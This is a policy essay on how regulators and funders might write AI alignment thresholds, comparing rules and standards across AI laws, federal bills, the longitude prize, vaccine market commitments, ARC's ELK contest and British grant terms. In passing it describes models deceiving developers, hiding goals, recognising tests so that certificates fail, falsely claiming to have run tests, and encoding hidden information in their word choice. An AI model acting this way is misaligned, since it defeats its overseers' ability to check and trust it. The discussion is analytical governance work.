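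Schuett and colleagues separate the question of who should specify a requirement from the question of how specific it should be. Legislators can specify it in a statute, an agency in regulations, and industry or a standards body in voluntary technical standards. For example, a statute might prohibit developers from releasing a model unless they have shown that it has no dangerous goals. Regulations could then specify what the developer's safety case must contain and who reviews it, and a technical standard could describe how to run a particular test. If researchers found a better test, only the technical standard would need to change.

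This arrangement puts the fastest-changing material in the document that is easiest to revise, but also moves power to whoever writes that document. If the agency accepts every safety case that follows the technical standard, developers will soon treat the standard as the law, whatever the statute says. If their own staff wrote most of the standard, they will have set their own threshold.

The right form also varies by practice. Schuett and colleagues apply their framework to nine safety practices, and their assumptions favour rules for some more than for others. A channel for reporting vulnerabilities could be a rule immediately, because anyone can check that it exists and setting it up requires no new research. Model evaluations are a mixed case. A law can fix when a developer must test and who receives the results, but a good test may soon become outdated. Responsible capability scaling,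 which means adding safeguards as models become more capable, needs the most judgement. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research four times since October 2024, and a legislature that had put the first version into a statute would probably not have finished amending it yet.

### What the numbers in current law do

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves most of its duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California.

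| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main safety duty | Who first decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer, subject to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | The developer |

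A computing threshold fits the economics of rules quite well when it is used to decide who has to comply. It is easy to write, and a developer can tell in advance whether it will be above the line. Mistakes also do little harm, because a threshold that covers too many models mostly creates paperwork for companies whose models are harmless.

The thresholds become outdated quickly. If leading developers increase their computing power 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, they go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 1.6 years. Anthropic also estimated that efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, after about 2.2 years a developer could match a model just above either threshold with a tenth of the computing power, and the new model would fall well below that threshold.

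The closest thing to an alignment threshold in European law is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must consider. It sets a standard, which each developer interprets first. The developer defines its own levels of risk, explains why it considers some of them acceptable, and promises to go ahead only if its model stays within those. The AI Office can challenge the explanation.

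In California, the developer's framework matters even more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But the law does not set a standard that the assessment results must meet. A developer could report that it considers a risk high and still release the model, as long as its own framework allowed this.

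The law's harm figures leave a similar gap, because they describe how bad an event would be but not how likely it is. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, gives New York's figure as 100 deaths. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 people for both states, probably because New York amended its bill to match California's. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of contributing to an accident that injures 60 people, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to ten million deaths. The second has the higher expected toll, 100 people against six, but somebody still has to decide whether a one in 100,000 chance is high enough for the law to cover.

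SB 53 does mention one kind of misalignment directly. According to the same briefing, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. Reports of these incidents help the state learn about such cases, but the provision does not require developers to show evidence of alignment before releasing a model. A developer that never looks for deception will also have little to report.

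California's law also gives developers a reason to write vague standards, because it enforces the frameworks they write themselves. The state can clearly enforce a commitment such as "we will not release a model that fails test T", but a company that writes "we will weigh all the evidence" can hardly ever break its word. In the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though staff had been discussing the change since before the law passed.

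The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example about burdens of proof, a delayed release cost $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay the penalty rather than delay.

More laws of this kind may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus, across state bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts and international approaches, that developers should write, publish and implement safety frameworks. Rules based on that consensus would require developers to explain how they judge safety but would leave open how safe their models should be.

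### What evidence would the federal proposals accept?

Congress had four main proposals before it in early December 2026: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan had revised, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. These are worth comparing with a public statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, organised in October 2025, and with a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

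| Proposal | Starting position | What evidence of alignment would permit development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | The developer may go ahead | It sets no binding safety standard to meet |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer may go ahead | None needed, unless somebody shows an imminent risk |
| MONITOR | The developer may not release | Enough to win approval |
| SAFE AI | The developer must meet government requirements | Whatever the government comes to require |
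| 2025 statement | Nobody may build superintelligence | Enough to create a broad scientific consensus |
| Superintelligence ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | None would be enough |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied mostly on disclosure. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would publish transparency reports, and an official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to verify the largest companies. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 50-day violation could cost as much as the delayed release in the example. The text drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, also counted loss of control and a model's deception of its developer as critical safety incidents, which developers would have to report, as in California.

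Even a long bill can leave most of its content to be settled later. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July text, lists what officials would still have to do: define which changes to a model count as a "substantial modification", review the thresholds for who is covered, and write the procedure for handling assessments. Some of this is ordinary administration, but the definition of "substantial" would matter a great deal to a developer that updates its model every few weeks.

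The MONITOR Act's approval requirement puts the burden on the developer to act first, but how much evidence is enough depends on the criteria for approval and how strictly officials apply them. Approval before release would also come too late for a model that is dangerous while its developer is still using it internally.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three regulatory bills, partly because it covers internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would set its requirements. CAISI could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The growth limits could become a numerical rule, though CAISI would have the same trouble with baselines that Anthropic has had, and the rule would restrict aligned and misaligned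 models equally. The oversight requirement is more closely related to alignment, but someone would still have to judge what counts as "meaningful" even after CAISI had specified the levels.

The bill's sponsors describe it in terms that fit both rules and standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy says it gives companies "clear rules", while Jacobs says it can adapt as the technology changes. Both could be right, since the bill leaves so much to CAISI. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That could be four or five generations of models, so Congress would be unwise to name any current test in the statute.

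The proposed ban on superintelligence would make measuring alignment unnecessary. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. Even a developer with a perfect proof of safety could not build a banned system unless Congress changed the law. The definition of superintelligence is therefore extremely important, because it alone would determine which systems are banned, with no additional test of alignment.

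The October 2025 statement, by contrast, calls for a prohibition that would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This condition is a pure standard. Like OpenAI's Superalignment goal, it doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them have to agree, or what evidence they would need.

A regulator could make the condition more like a rule. For example, it could appoint a panel of 50 researchers and require 45 of them to agree, in a secret ballot, that a named project was safe. The votes would be easy to count, but people would then argue about who sat on the panel. If half of all qualified researchers thought the project safe, a randomly chosen panel would almost never produce 45 votes in favour, while a government that could choose the members could easily get them. Experts can also all be wrong for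 the same reason, especially about a kind of system that nobody has yet built.

The vagueness mostly favours caution, which makes it less of a problem. As long as people disagree about whether there is a consensus, there probably isn't one, so the prohibition stays.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay the independent evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their evaluation.

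The draft contains figures, as a rule would, but "foreseeable" and "imminent" are standards, and the government would have to satisfy both. That would be very hard in alignment cases, because someone who suspects that a model has hidden goals can seldom say when it will act on them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

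Whether a regulator allows or blocks models by default can matter more than whether it uses rules or standards. Suppose two regulators are equally good at judging models, but one allows a release only if it is 95% sure the model is safe, while the other blocks a release only if it is 95% sure the model is dangerous. If both think a model is between 5% and 95% likely to be safe, the first will block it and the second will allow it. Because no one can yet prove much about alignment, this range may include most of the models that matter.

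### Could a number do the job?

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. They argue that developers set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so a company with a weak or unverifiable threshold puts pressure on the others to match it. In one of their examples, cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, and Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold.

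For misuse, they propose measuring everything in expected harm. For each way of attacking, a regulator would estimate:

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

Expected harm is the number of attempts (N) multiplied by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The regulator would calculate this with and without AI, then take the difference. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

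They then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model, with public access through the developer's own servers set at 1. If access for a few trusted partners counts as 0.2, the same model adds $25 million in harm. If publishing the model for anyone to copy and modify counts as 3, it adds $375 million. With a limit of $100 million, the developer could give the model to trusted partners but would need better safeguards for either kind of public release. This is an advantage over a threshold based only on capabilities, since the same ability can be much more dangerous in some settings than in others.

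P can also change faster than one might expect. If every stage of an attack has to work, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of ten stages has about an 11% chance of succeeding overall. Raising the chance at each stage to 90% raises the overall chance to about 35%.

The weak point of a limit on annual losses is the data. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that made cybercrime 1% worse would add $5 billion a year on the central estimate, between $1 billion and $10 billion within the interval, and $166 million if the regulator counted only reported losses. A limit of $1 billion a year would permit or forbid the same model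 depending on which baseline the regulator chose. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their values as illustrative.

The paper applies the same method to biological weapons and concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a number. This may be its most useful part for a legislator. A method that sometimes gives no answer is more trustworthy than one that always produces a figure, and this one also shows what evidence someone would have to collect before setting a number.

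They treat automated AI research differently, because it has no single route to harm. A regulator would measure AI progress, work out its usual trend and check whether a new model had broken it. They say this threshold covers the language Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use. It would still depend on the choice of baseline, as Anthropic's does.

None of this measures alignment. The paper treats misalignment as one of several dangers that faster research could make worse, and a perfectly aligned model could break the trend as easily as a misaligned one. Extending the formula to misalignment would also be difficult. A regulator can estimate N for criminals from their long record of attempts, but there is no comparable record for models with the goal of escaping human control. P would also have to include the chance that a model had that goal, which is what the regulator is trying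 to find out.

A second proposal draws on aviation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major framework for regulating AI defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a way to verify it. They propose that a public authority first decide how often a system may fail and in what range of conditions. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, and the system would pass if that limit were below the authority's figure.

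The tool works without access to the system's internals. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a road, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores fit a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the tool can calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen level of confidence. It repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

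Earlier researchers checked Levy and Perl's tool on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for another program to calculate the exact answer. The tool's answers differed from the exact ones by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. But when the acceptable failure rate is low, the margin for sampling error must also be small, which requires many more inputs. The tool uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for almost any data but needs large samples. With this formula, a regulator needs about 15,000 inputs to get the margin down to one percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 150 million to get it down to a hundredth of a point, because a margin 100 times smaller needs 10,000 times as many inputs.

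Language models are even harder to certify. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve may not fit these models when the altered copies contain random spelling errors. They also cite research in which trivial formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. This is a good reason not to trust a single benchmark score, but it also means a certificate would have to cover many variations.

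A more basic problem is that the tool treats failures as accidents. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks by hostile outsiders, which is reasonable for a car's braking system. But a misaligned model could itself be the attacker. If it can recognise tests, the certificate would be accurate for test conditions but worthless for predicting how the model behaves in actual use.

A numerical threshold might work for narrow kinds of honesty. Suppose a regulator set a maximum rate of 1 in 10,000 for models claiming to have run a test when they had not. The regulator could check each claim against records of the model's actions, and finding no false claims in about 30,000 random cases from real use would give 95% confidence that the model met the threshold. The rule would be worthwhile, though a model could satisfy it and still be dangerous in other ways.

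Levy and Perl's division of labour is useful even where their statistics don't help. How much risk the public should accept is a political question, and a legislature can answer it in advance. It could, for instance, require a regulator to be 99% sure before approving a model for unsupervised research. The regulator would still have to judge whether the evidence justified that confidence, but neither it nor the developer could quietly settle for 80%.

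### Who wants rules, and who wants standards?

Some people who want rules are really concerned with who sets the requirements and whether they are binding. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urges the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signatories object to companies writing their own requirements. A binding requirement to "make a strong case that the model is safe" would meet their demand as well as a pass mark would, if a government body judged the case.

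Equal treatment is a better argument for rules in particular, and Anterola and colleagues rely on it. A common minimum would treat every company alike and let outsiders compare them. Under a standard, two companies with similar evidence might get different decisions, and the one that fared worse would suspect favouritism. Rules are also easier to enforce, as Schuett and colleagues concede.

Rules also limit what officials can do, which matters when they can stop a product worth billions. According to the Center for American Progress, the government formalised the practice of approving models when it cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A published threshold would have let OpenAI's rivals see whether they could expect the same treatment. Without one, an official could delay a company's model for political reasons, or approve a friend's, and justify either decision as caution.

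Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in responding to the concern that officials will have too much discretion. That concern has some merit, even though the company would benefit if regulators had only a narrow power to block models. The draft is wrong to limit discretion by making intervention very difficult. A legislature could instead require officials to publish their reasons, meet a deadline and treat similar models alike, while keeping the burden of proof on the developer.

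The main argument for standards, which Schuett and colleagues make, is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules for most safety practices. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, supports this by reporting that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even cyber and biological capabilities. The framework would have CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

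The same critique also gives reason for caution about standards. It objects that the framework bases evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability on the term "severe risk" without defining it. It also compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A legislature can leave a term open for someone to define with experience, but this only helps if someone has that job and does it promptly.

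For that reason, it matters who judges in the first few years. ARI argues that no independent market for checking AI developers exists yet, so the government should do the work at first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved, while keeping the power to step in. This fits well with Schuett and colleagues' plan, because the government would itself see the early cases from which later rules would have to come. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations from the beginning, which might start faster if enough competent ones existed.

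On this evidence, a regulator writing an alignment threshold today should use rules for coverage, access and deadlines, and a standard for whether the model is aligned enough. The developer should carry the burden of proof, and someone outside the company should decide whether the model meets the standard. A numerical pass mark for alignment as a whole would require measurements that nobody can yet make.

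A simple number can still help by giving the judge time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anyone can check a waiting period, and it needs no theory of alignment. But METR took 52 days to review one section of a Risk Report, so a 14-day wait would have covered little more than a quarter of that review. A 60-day wait would have been long enough if the reviewers got access on the first day and had the power to extend the wait.

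## How should funders write alignment milestones?

A funder can choose whom it pays, while a regulator has to deal with every company that applies. The funder can therefore do much of its judging before any milestone falls due. A foundation that picks researchers who would work on alignment anyway needs fewer conditions to keep them working on it. It can also stop paying without showing that anything is dangerous, and it can reward a result nobody described beforehand.

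But a funder can't force a developer to hand over a model or its test records, and good researchers can go elsewhere if they dislike the funder's terms.

Funders mostly tie money to results in three ways. A staged grant pays researchers while they work, and later payments depend on progress. A prize pays whoever produces a result. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy, at a stated price, a product that does not exist yet.

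| Form | What the funder has to describe beforehand | When it pays | Who loses money if the research fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grant | The work, and what would justify the next payment | During the work | Mostly the funder |
| Prize | The result | After the result | The researchers |
| Advance purchase commitment | The product and its price | When people start using the product | The researchers |
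| Retrospective prize | Nothing | After the result | The researchers |

Suppose each attempt to develop a method for detecting deception costs $400,000 and has a one-in-five chance of working. A group that pays its own costs needs a prize of at least $2 million to break even on average. A funder that gives grants will also spend about $2 million per success, because it will fund about five attempts for each one that works. The main difference is that a prize puts the risk on research groups, and few small ones could survive four failures. But with a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed.

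### The longitude prize

In the early eighteenth century, sailors could find their latitude from the sun but had no reliable way to find their longitude. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time in London can compare it with local time to work out how far east or west of London the ship is. A clock could in principle keep London time, but no clock of the period was accurate enough at sea. Astronomers hoped to find London time from the moon's position among the stars, but this required better tables and a lot of calculation.

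In 1714 Parliament offered a reward for any method of finding longitude at sea. A method accurate to one degree, or 60 geographical miles, would earn £10,000, and one accurate to two thirds of that distance would earn £15,000, according to the text of the Act transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich. The top reward of £20,000 required accuracy to within half a degree, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. Half a degree of longitude equals two minutes of time, so to win the top reward on a six-week voyage, a clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day.

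The bands made small measurement errors matter less. With a single limit of 30 miles, the whole £20,000 could have depended on whether the error was 29 miles or 31, but with the bands only £5,000 did.

The Act also set out how to test a method. Half of the reward was due once a majority of the Commissioners (later known as the Board of Longitude) agreed that the method kept ships safe near dangerous coasts, and the other half once a ship had sailed to a port in the West Indies without exceeding the permitted error. But the method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", a phrase quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's catalogue of the Commissioners' papers. The Commissioners would decide what that meant.

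John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, took his first sea clock to Lisbon in 1736. From 1737 the Board of Longitude gave him a series of grants, starting with £250, and he spent more than twenty years improving his clocks. Harrison could not have paid for decades of work himself, so the longitude prize depended partly on staged grants.

In 1761 John Harrison's son William sailed to Jamaica with a large watch, now called H4. By the Harrisons' reckoning it was about five seconds slow on arrival, an error of little more than a mile. The Board of Longitude was not satisfied, because it thought nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough to check the result, and because the Harrisons had not agreed with it beforehand on how to correct for the watch's usual daily drift. Even with a numerical rule, the two sides could argue over the result because they had not agreed on how to measure it.

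For a second trial, in 1764, the Board sent astronomers ahead to Barbados to measure the island's longitude. The watch was wrong by about 39 seconds, or just under ten miles, a third of the error allowed for the top reward. The Board accepted that the watch had met the limit, but doubted that one watch, which had taken years to make and only Harrison understood, counted as a practicable method.

A new Act in 1765 offered Harrison half of the £20,000 once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. To get the rest, he had to show that other watches of the same kind could perform as well. Harrison took the watch apart in front of a panel of experts and received the first half that year, but he never persuaded the Board to award him the second. He appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament paid him £8,750. By then he was 80 and had received about £23,000 in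 total, more than the full prize.

The choice of adjudicators made the dispute worse. The Astronomer Royal sat on the Board by right. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, two holders of that post, James Bradley and Nevil Maskelyne, strongly favoured the astronomical method, and such men often supervised the trials. Maskelyne tested H4 at Greenwich in 1766 and 1767 and reported unfavourably on it. He may have been right about how the watch performed there, but Harrison had good reason to object to him as the tester.

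The accuracy limits were a rule, and the voyage to Barbados settled whether Harrison had met them. The long dispute was mostly about whether his watch was "practicable and useful at sea", which was a standard. Both sides had a reasonable case. A navy needs hundreds of timekeepers, so a single watch that nobody else could make was of little use. But Harrison had worked for decades on the understanding that one successful voyage would be enough, and Parliament didn't specify that others had to be able to copy the watch until after the voyage.

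Parliament could have avoided much of this by requiring from the beginning that a second maker build a working copy from the inventor's description. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, finished a copy of H4 in 1769, and it performed very well on James Cook's second voyage. This requirement would have turned most of the standard into a rule, although somebody would still have had to decide whether the copies were too expensive. In 1774 Parliament replaced the earlier Acts with one that halved the top reward and required long trials of two timekeepers built to the same design.

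The rule's great advantage was that it did not specify a method. Isaac Newton had told Parliament in 1714 that nobody had yet made a watch accurate enough. A committee of astronomers choosing whom to fund might never have chosen a provincial clockmaker, but he could show that his watch met a numerical limit.

### Buying something that does not exist yet

In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse a way to pay for products that poor countries need but can't afford. Donors set aside a fund and promise to add a fixed subsidy to each unit those countries buy, until the money runs out. Kremer and colleagues treat this as a solution to the hold-up problem, in which one side invests and the other then takes advantage of the investment. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a vaccine factory, after which each dose costs $2 to make. If a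 buyer then offers $2.10 a dose, the company will do better to accept than to leave the factory idle. A company that expects this won't build the factory, but it might if someone has promised a good price in advance.

Donors committed $1.5 billion to a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers could receive up to $7 a dose at first, and in return promised to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50. The donors also published a detailed specification. For example, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in the target region and meet requirements for doses, packaging and storage.

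An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met this specification, and it could relax the requirements but not tighten them. One-way tightening suits a developer's own promises, because a developer may be tempted to loosen a milestone it sets for itself. But a funder may be tempted to demand more once somebody else has done the expensive work, which is why Harrison would have been much better off with such a committee.

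By 2020, manufacturers had developed three vaccines under the pilot and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, according to Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*. But nobody knows how many of the children would have been vaccinated without the pilot, and Kremer and colleagues helped to design it, so they are not neutral judges. Two of the three vaccines were also close to completion when the pilot began, so it is better evidence about how to get a nearly finished product to people than about how to develop a new one.

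This difference matters a great deal for alignment. Kremer and colleagues conclude that the best design depends heavily on how far along a product is. When a vaccine is nearly finished, published trials show whether it works, and a donor can describe fairly accurately what it wants to buy. When a vaccine is many years away, the researchers know much more than the donor about whether it will succeed, and a specification written now may miss what makes a vaccine useful. Making countries pay part of the price then helps, because they won't pay for a vaccine that meets the specification but nobody wants.

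Most alignment results are distant in this sense. A funder could still use a shared payment. For example, it could offer $1 million for each of the first ten developers to adopt an approved tool for detecting deception, as long as each developer also paid $100,000 of its own money. The makers of a tool that worked only in the laboratory would then earn little.

A developer's purchase of a deception detector would be evidence that the tool is usable, but not that it is accurate. The developer might prefer a detector that seldom finds anything, whereas a country that buys a vaccine wants its children to stay healthy. A funder would therefore also need an independent test, such as whether the tool catches deception that researchers have planted.

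### A prize for ideas that might fail

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran a contest on a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay written for possible entrants, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through cameras, which a robber or the AI might tamper with. The aim is to train the AI to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

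An AI can earn the same rewards by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases people can't tell which answer to reward.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for describing a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already listed. A counterexample is a possible situation in which the method would produce an AI that gives false answers. A proposal could win even if ARC defeated it with a new counterexample, so ARC was willing to pay for methods that failed in an instructive way. ARC also offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either very promising or hard to defeat.

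The list of counterexamples served as a rule, but ARC could change it during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish a counterexample that later entries would also have to handle. Someone who began in January could find the requirement stricter by February. ARC reduced this risk by offering to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track. It also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest.

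According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by how many good entries it received, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

ARC's hardest decisions were about what counted as a new counterexample. Many entrants proposed rewarding the AI for answers that helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest AI could defeat the simplest versions by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought an AI could almost always do this, so it gave these versions only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick, for example by limiting how the AI could phrase its answers. ARC gave them prizes because defeating their proposals took a further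 pessimistic assumption about how the AI might hide information. Another group of proposals failed for a reason that was technically new but had the same structure as a listed counterexample, and ARC was unsure whether that deserved a prize.

ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgements, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct mistakes. A regulator could not defend decisions made like this, but they were tolerable in a contest with small prizes. Spending an extra five hours on each of the 197 proposals to make the decisions more consistent would have taken nearly 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one researcher's time, and the main benefit would have been fairer decisions about who got $5,000.

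ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to work on it later. If some of them did, the contest may have been a bargain even though it produced no solution. The list of awards doesn't show whether they did, so a funder with the same aim would have to find out what the entrants worked on afterwards.

### What current alignment funders ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a coalition of funders called the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That is an average of roughly £450,000 per project.

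AISI's funding terms look strict. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. When a project ends, staff check the final report to see whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund pays in the same way, according to AISI's *Grants*.

What researchers agree to deliver determines whether they can meet a milestone when their method fails. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists research papers, code, experiments and prototypes among the acceptable deliverables. If the method doesn't work, a group can still meet the milestone "test this method and write up the result", but not "halve the rate of deception".

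The Alignment Project's government money comes with a model contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement* from DSIT, the department that AISI belongs to. Other members of the coalition may use different terms. The contract combines specific rules, in a schedule of instalments and deliverables, with a broad standard under which a group is in default if the department considers its progress unsatisfactory. The department can then suspend the grant, reduce it, end it, or demand back everything it has paid, although it must give the group a reasonable chance to fix any problem that the department thinks can be fixed. After any review, the department can also redefine the measures of success, while the researchers may not change the funded work at all.

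Payment in arrears also affects who can apply. A group that spends £40,000 a month would claim its March costs in mid-April and might be paid in mid-May, when it would have spent about £100,000 since the start of March. A university can easily wait for that money, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI can make one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government funder, leaves more to negotiation. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for teams to build the programme's software, had applicants draft their own quarterly milestones and then revise them with ARIA's staff. After 12 months, ARIA would decide whether each project should continue, change direction or close. Some teams would have to show at that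 point that they understood what the software had to do, before they built most of it. This is a sensible early milestone because a team can meet it honestly while the hard part is still unfinished.

ARIA had intended to fund a new phase of machine learning research from the start of 2026, and had asked applicants to propose technical milestones lasting until the end of 2027. It later moved away from that plan and also cancelled a second round of applications in areas such as energy. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that leading AI models had advanced faster than the agency expected. But ARIA let the application projects already under way run to their scheduled end. A funder that does this can change its plans as the research changes without cutting short the projects it has already funded.

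ARIA's next call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has shorter cycles. Teams use AI to build software and prove that it is secure. They build for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and everyone spends the eighth week reviewing the work and choosing a new target. ARIA applies a standard to the builders, judging the overall strength of their case that the software is secure and the software's practical value. The attackers work under something closer to a set of rules, a commercial contract with acceptance criteria and payments tied to each cycle. The difference makes sense because the attackers provide a similar service every eight weeks, while the builders' task keeps changing. Proving that software is secure is easier to define than showing that a model is aligned, but alignment funders could copy the schedule.

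Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that the funder expects to spend about $40 million on a call for technical safety research, and substantially more if the applications are good enough, so the budget depends partly on a judgement of quality. The funder's staff also approach researchers about neglected work, according to a page from the training programme MATS (*Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*). This approach lets a funder support work that no call covers.

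Philanthropic funders can also change their minds quickly. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals for AI forecasting tools on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was closing the fund behind the call. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. Applicants had presumably spent weeks on those proposals, and no milestone could have protected them from the fund's closure.

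### Who decides what the contract leaves out?

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation that could arise. All research contracts are incomplete, because a funder that could list every possible finding and the right response to each would hardly need the research.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract leaves something open, it matters who has the right to decide it. The party with this right can protect its own investment, while the other party will invest less because it may lose the benefit. Under the British model contract, either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice, so a research group will hesitate to hire a specialist for two years, even if the project badly needs one.

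The funder and the researchers may also both know something that neither can prove. For example, a method for detecting deception might work only on the examples in the researchers' paper. Both sides may realise this after a few conversations, but a court would struggle to confirm it. A rule that a court can enforce has to rely on facts that outsiders can check. A funder that cares about anything else has to use a standard, which gives somebody discretion.

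Even so, the funder need not have all of the discretion. It could let the researchers change their methods freely and keep only the right to approve a change of topic. It could ask an independent researcher to decide whether progress was satisfactory, or promise to cover three months of salaries if it ended a project early. The British contract already gives researchers the important right to own what they invent, and the department receives only a licence to use it.

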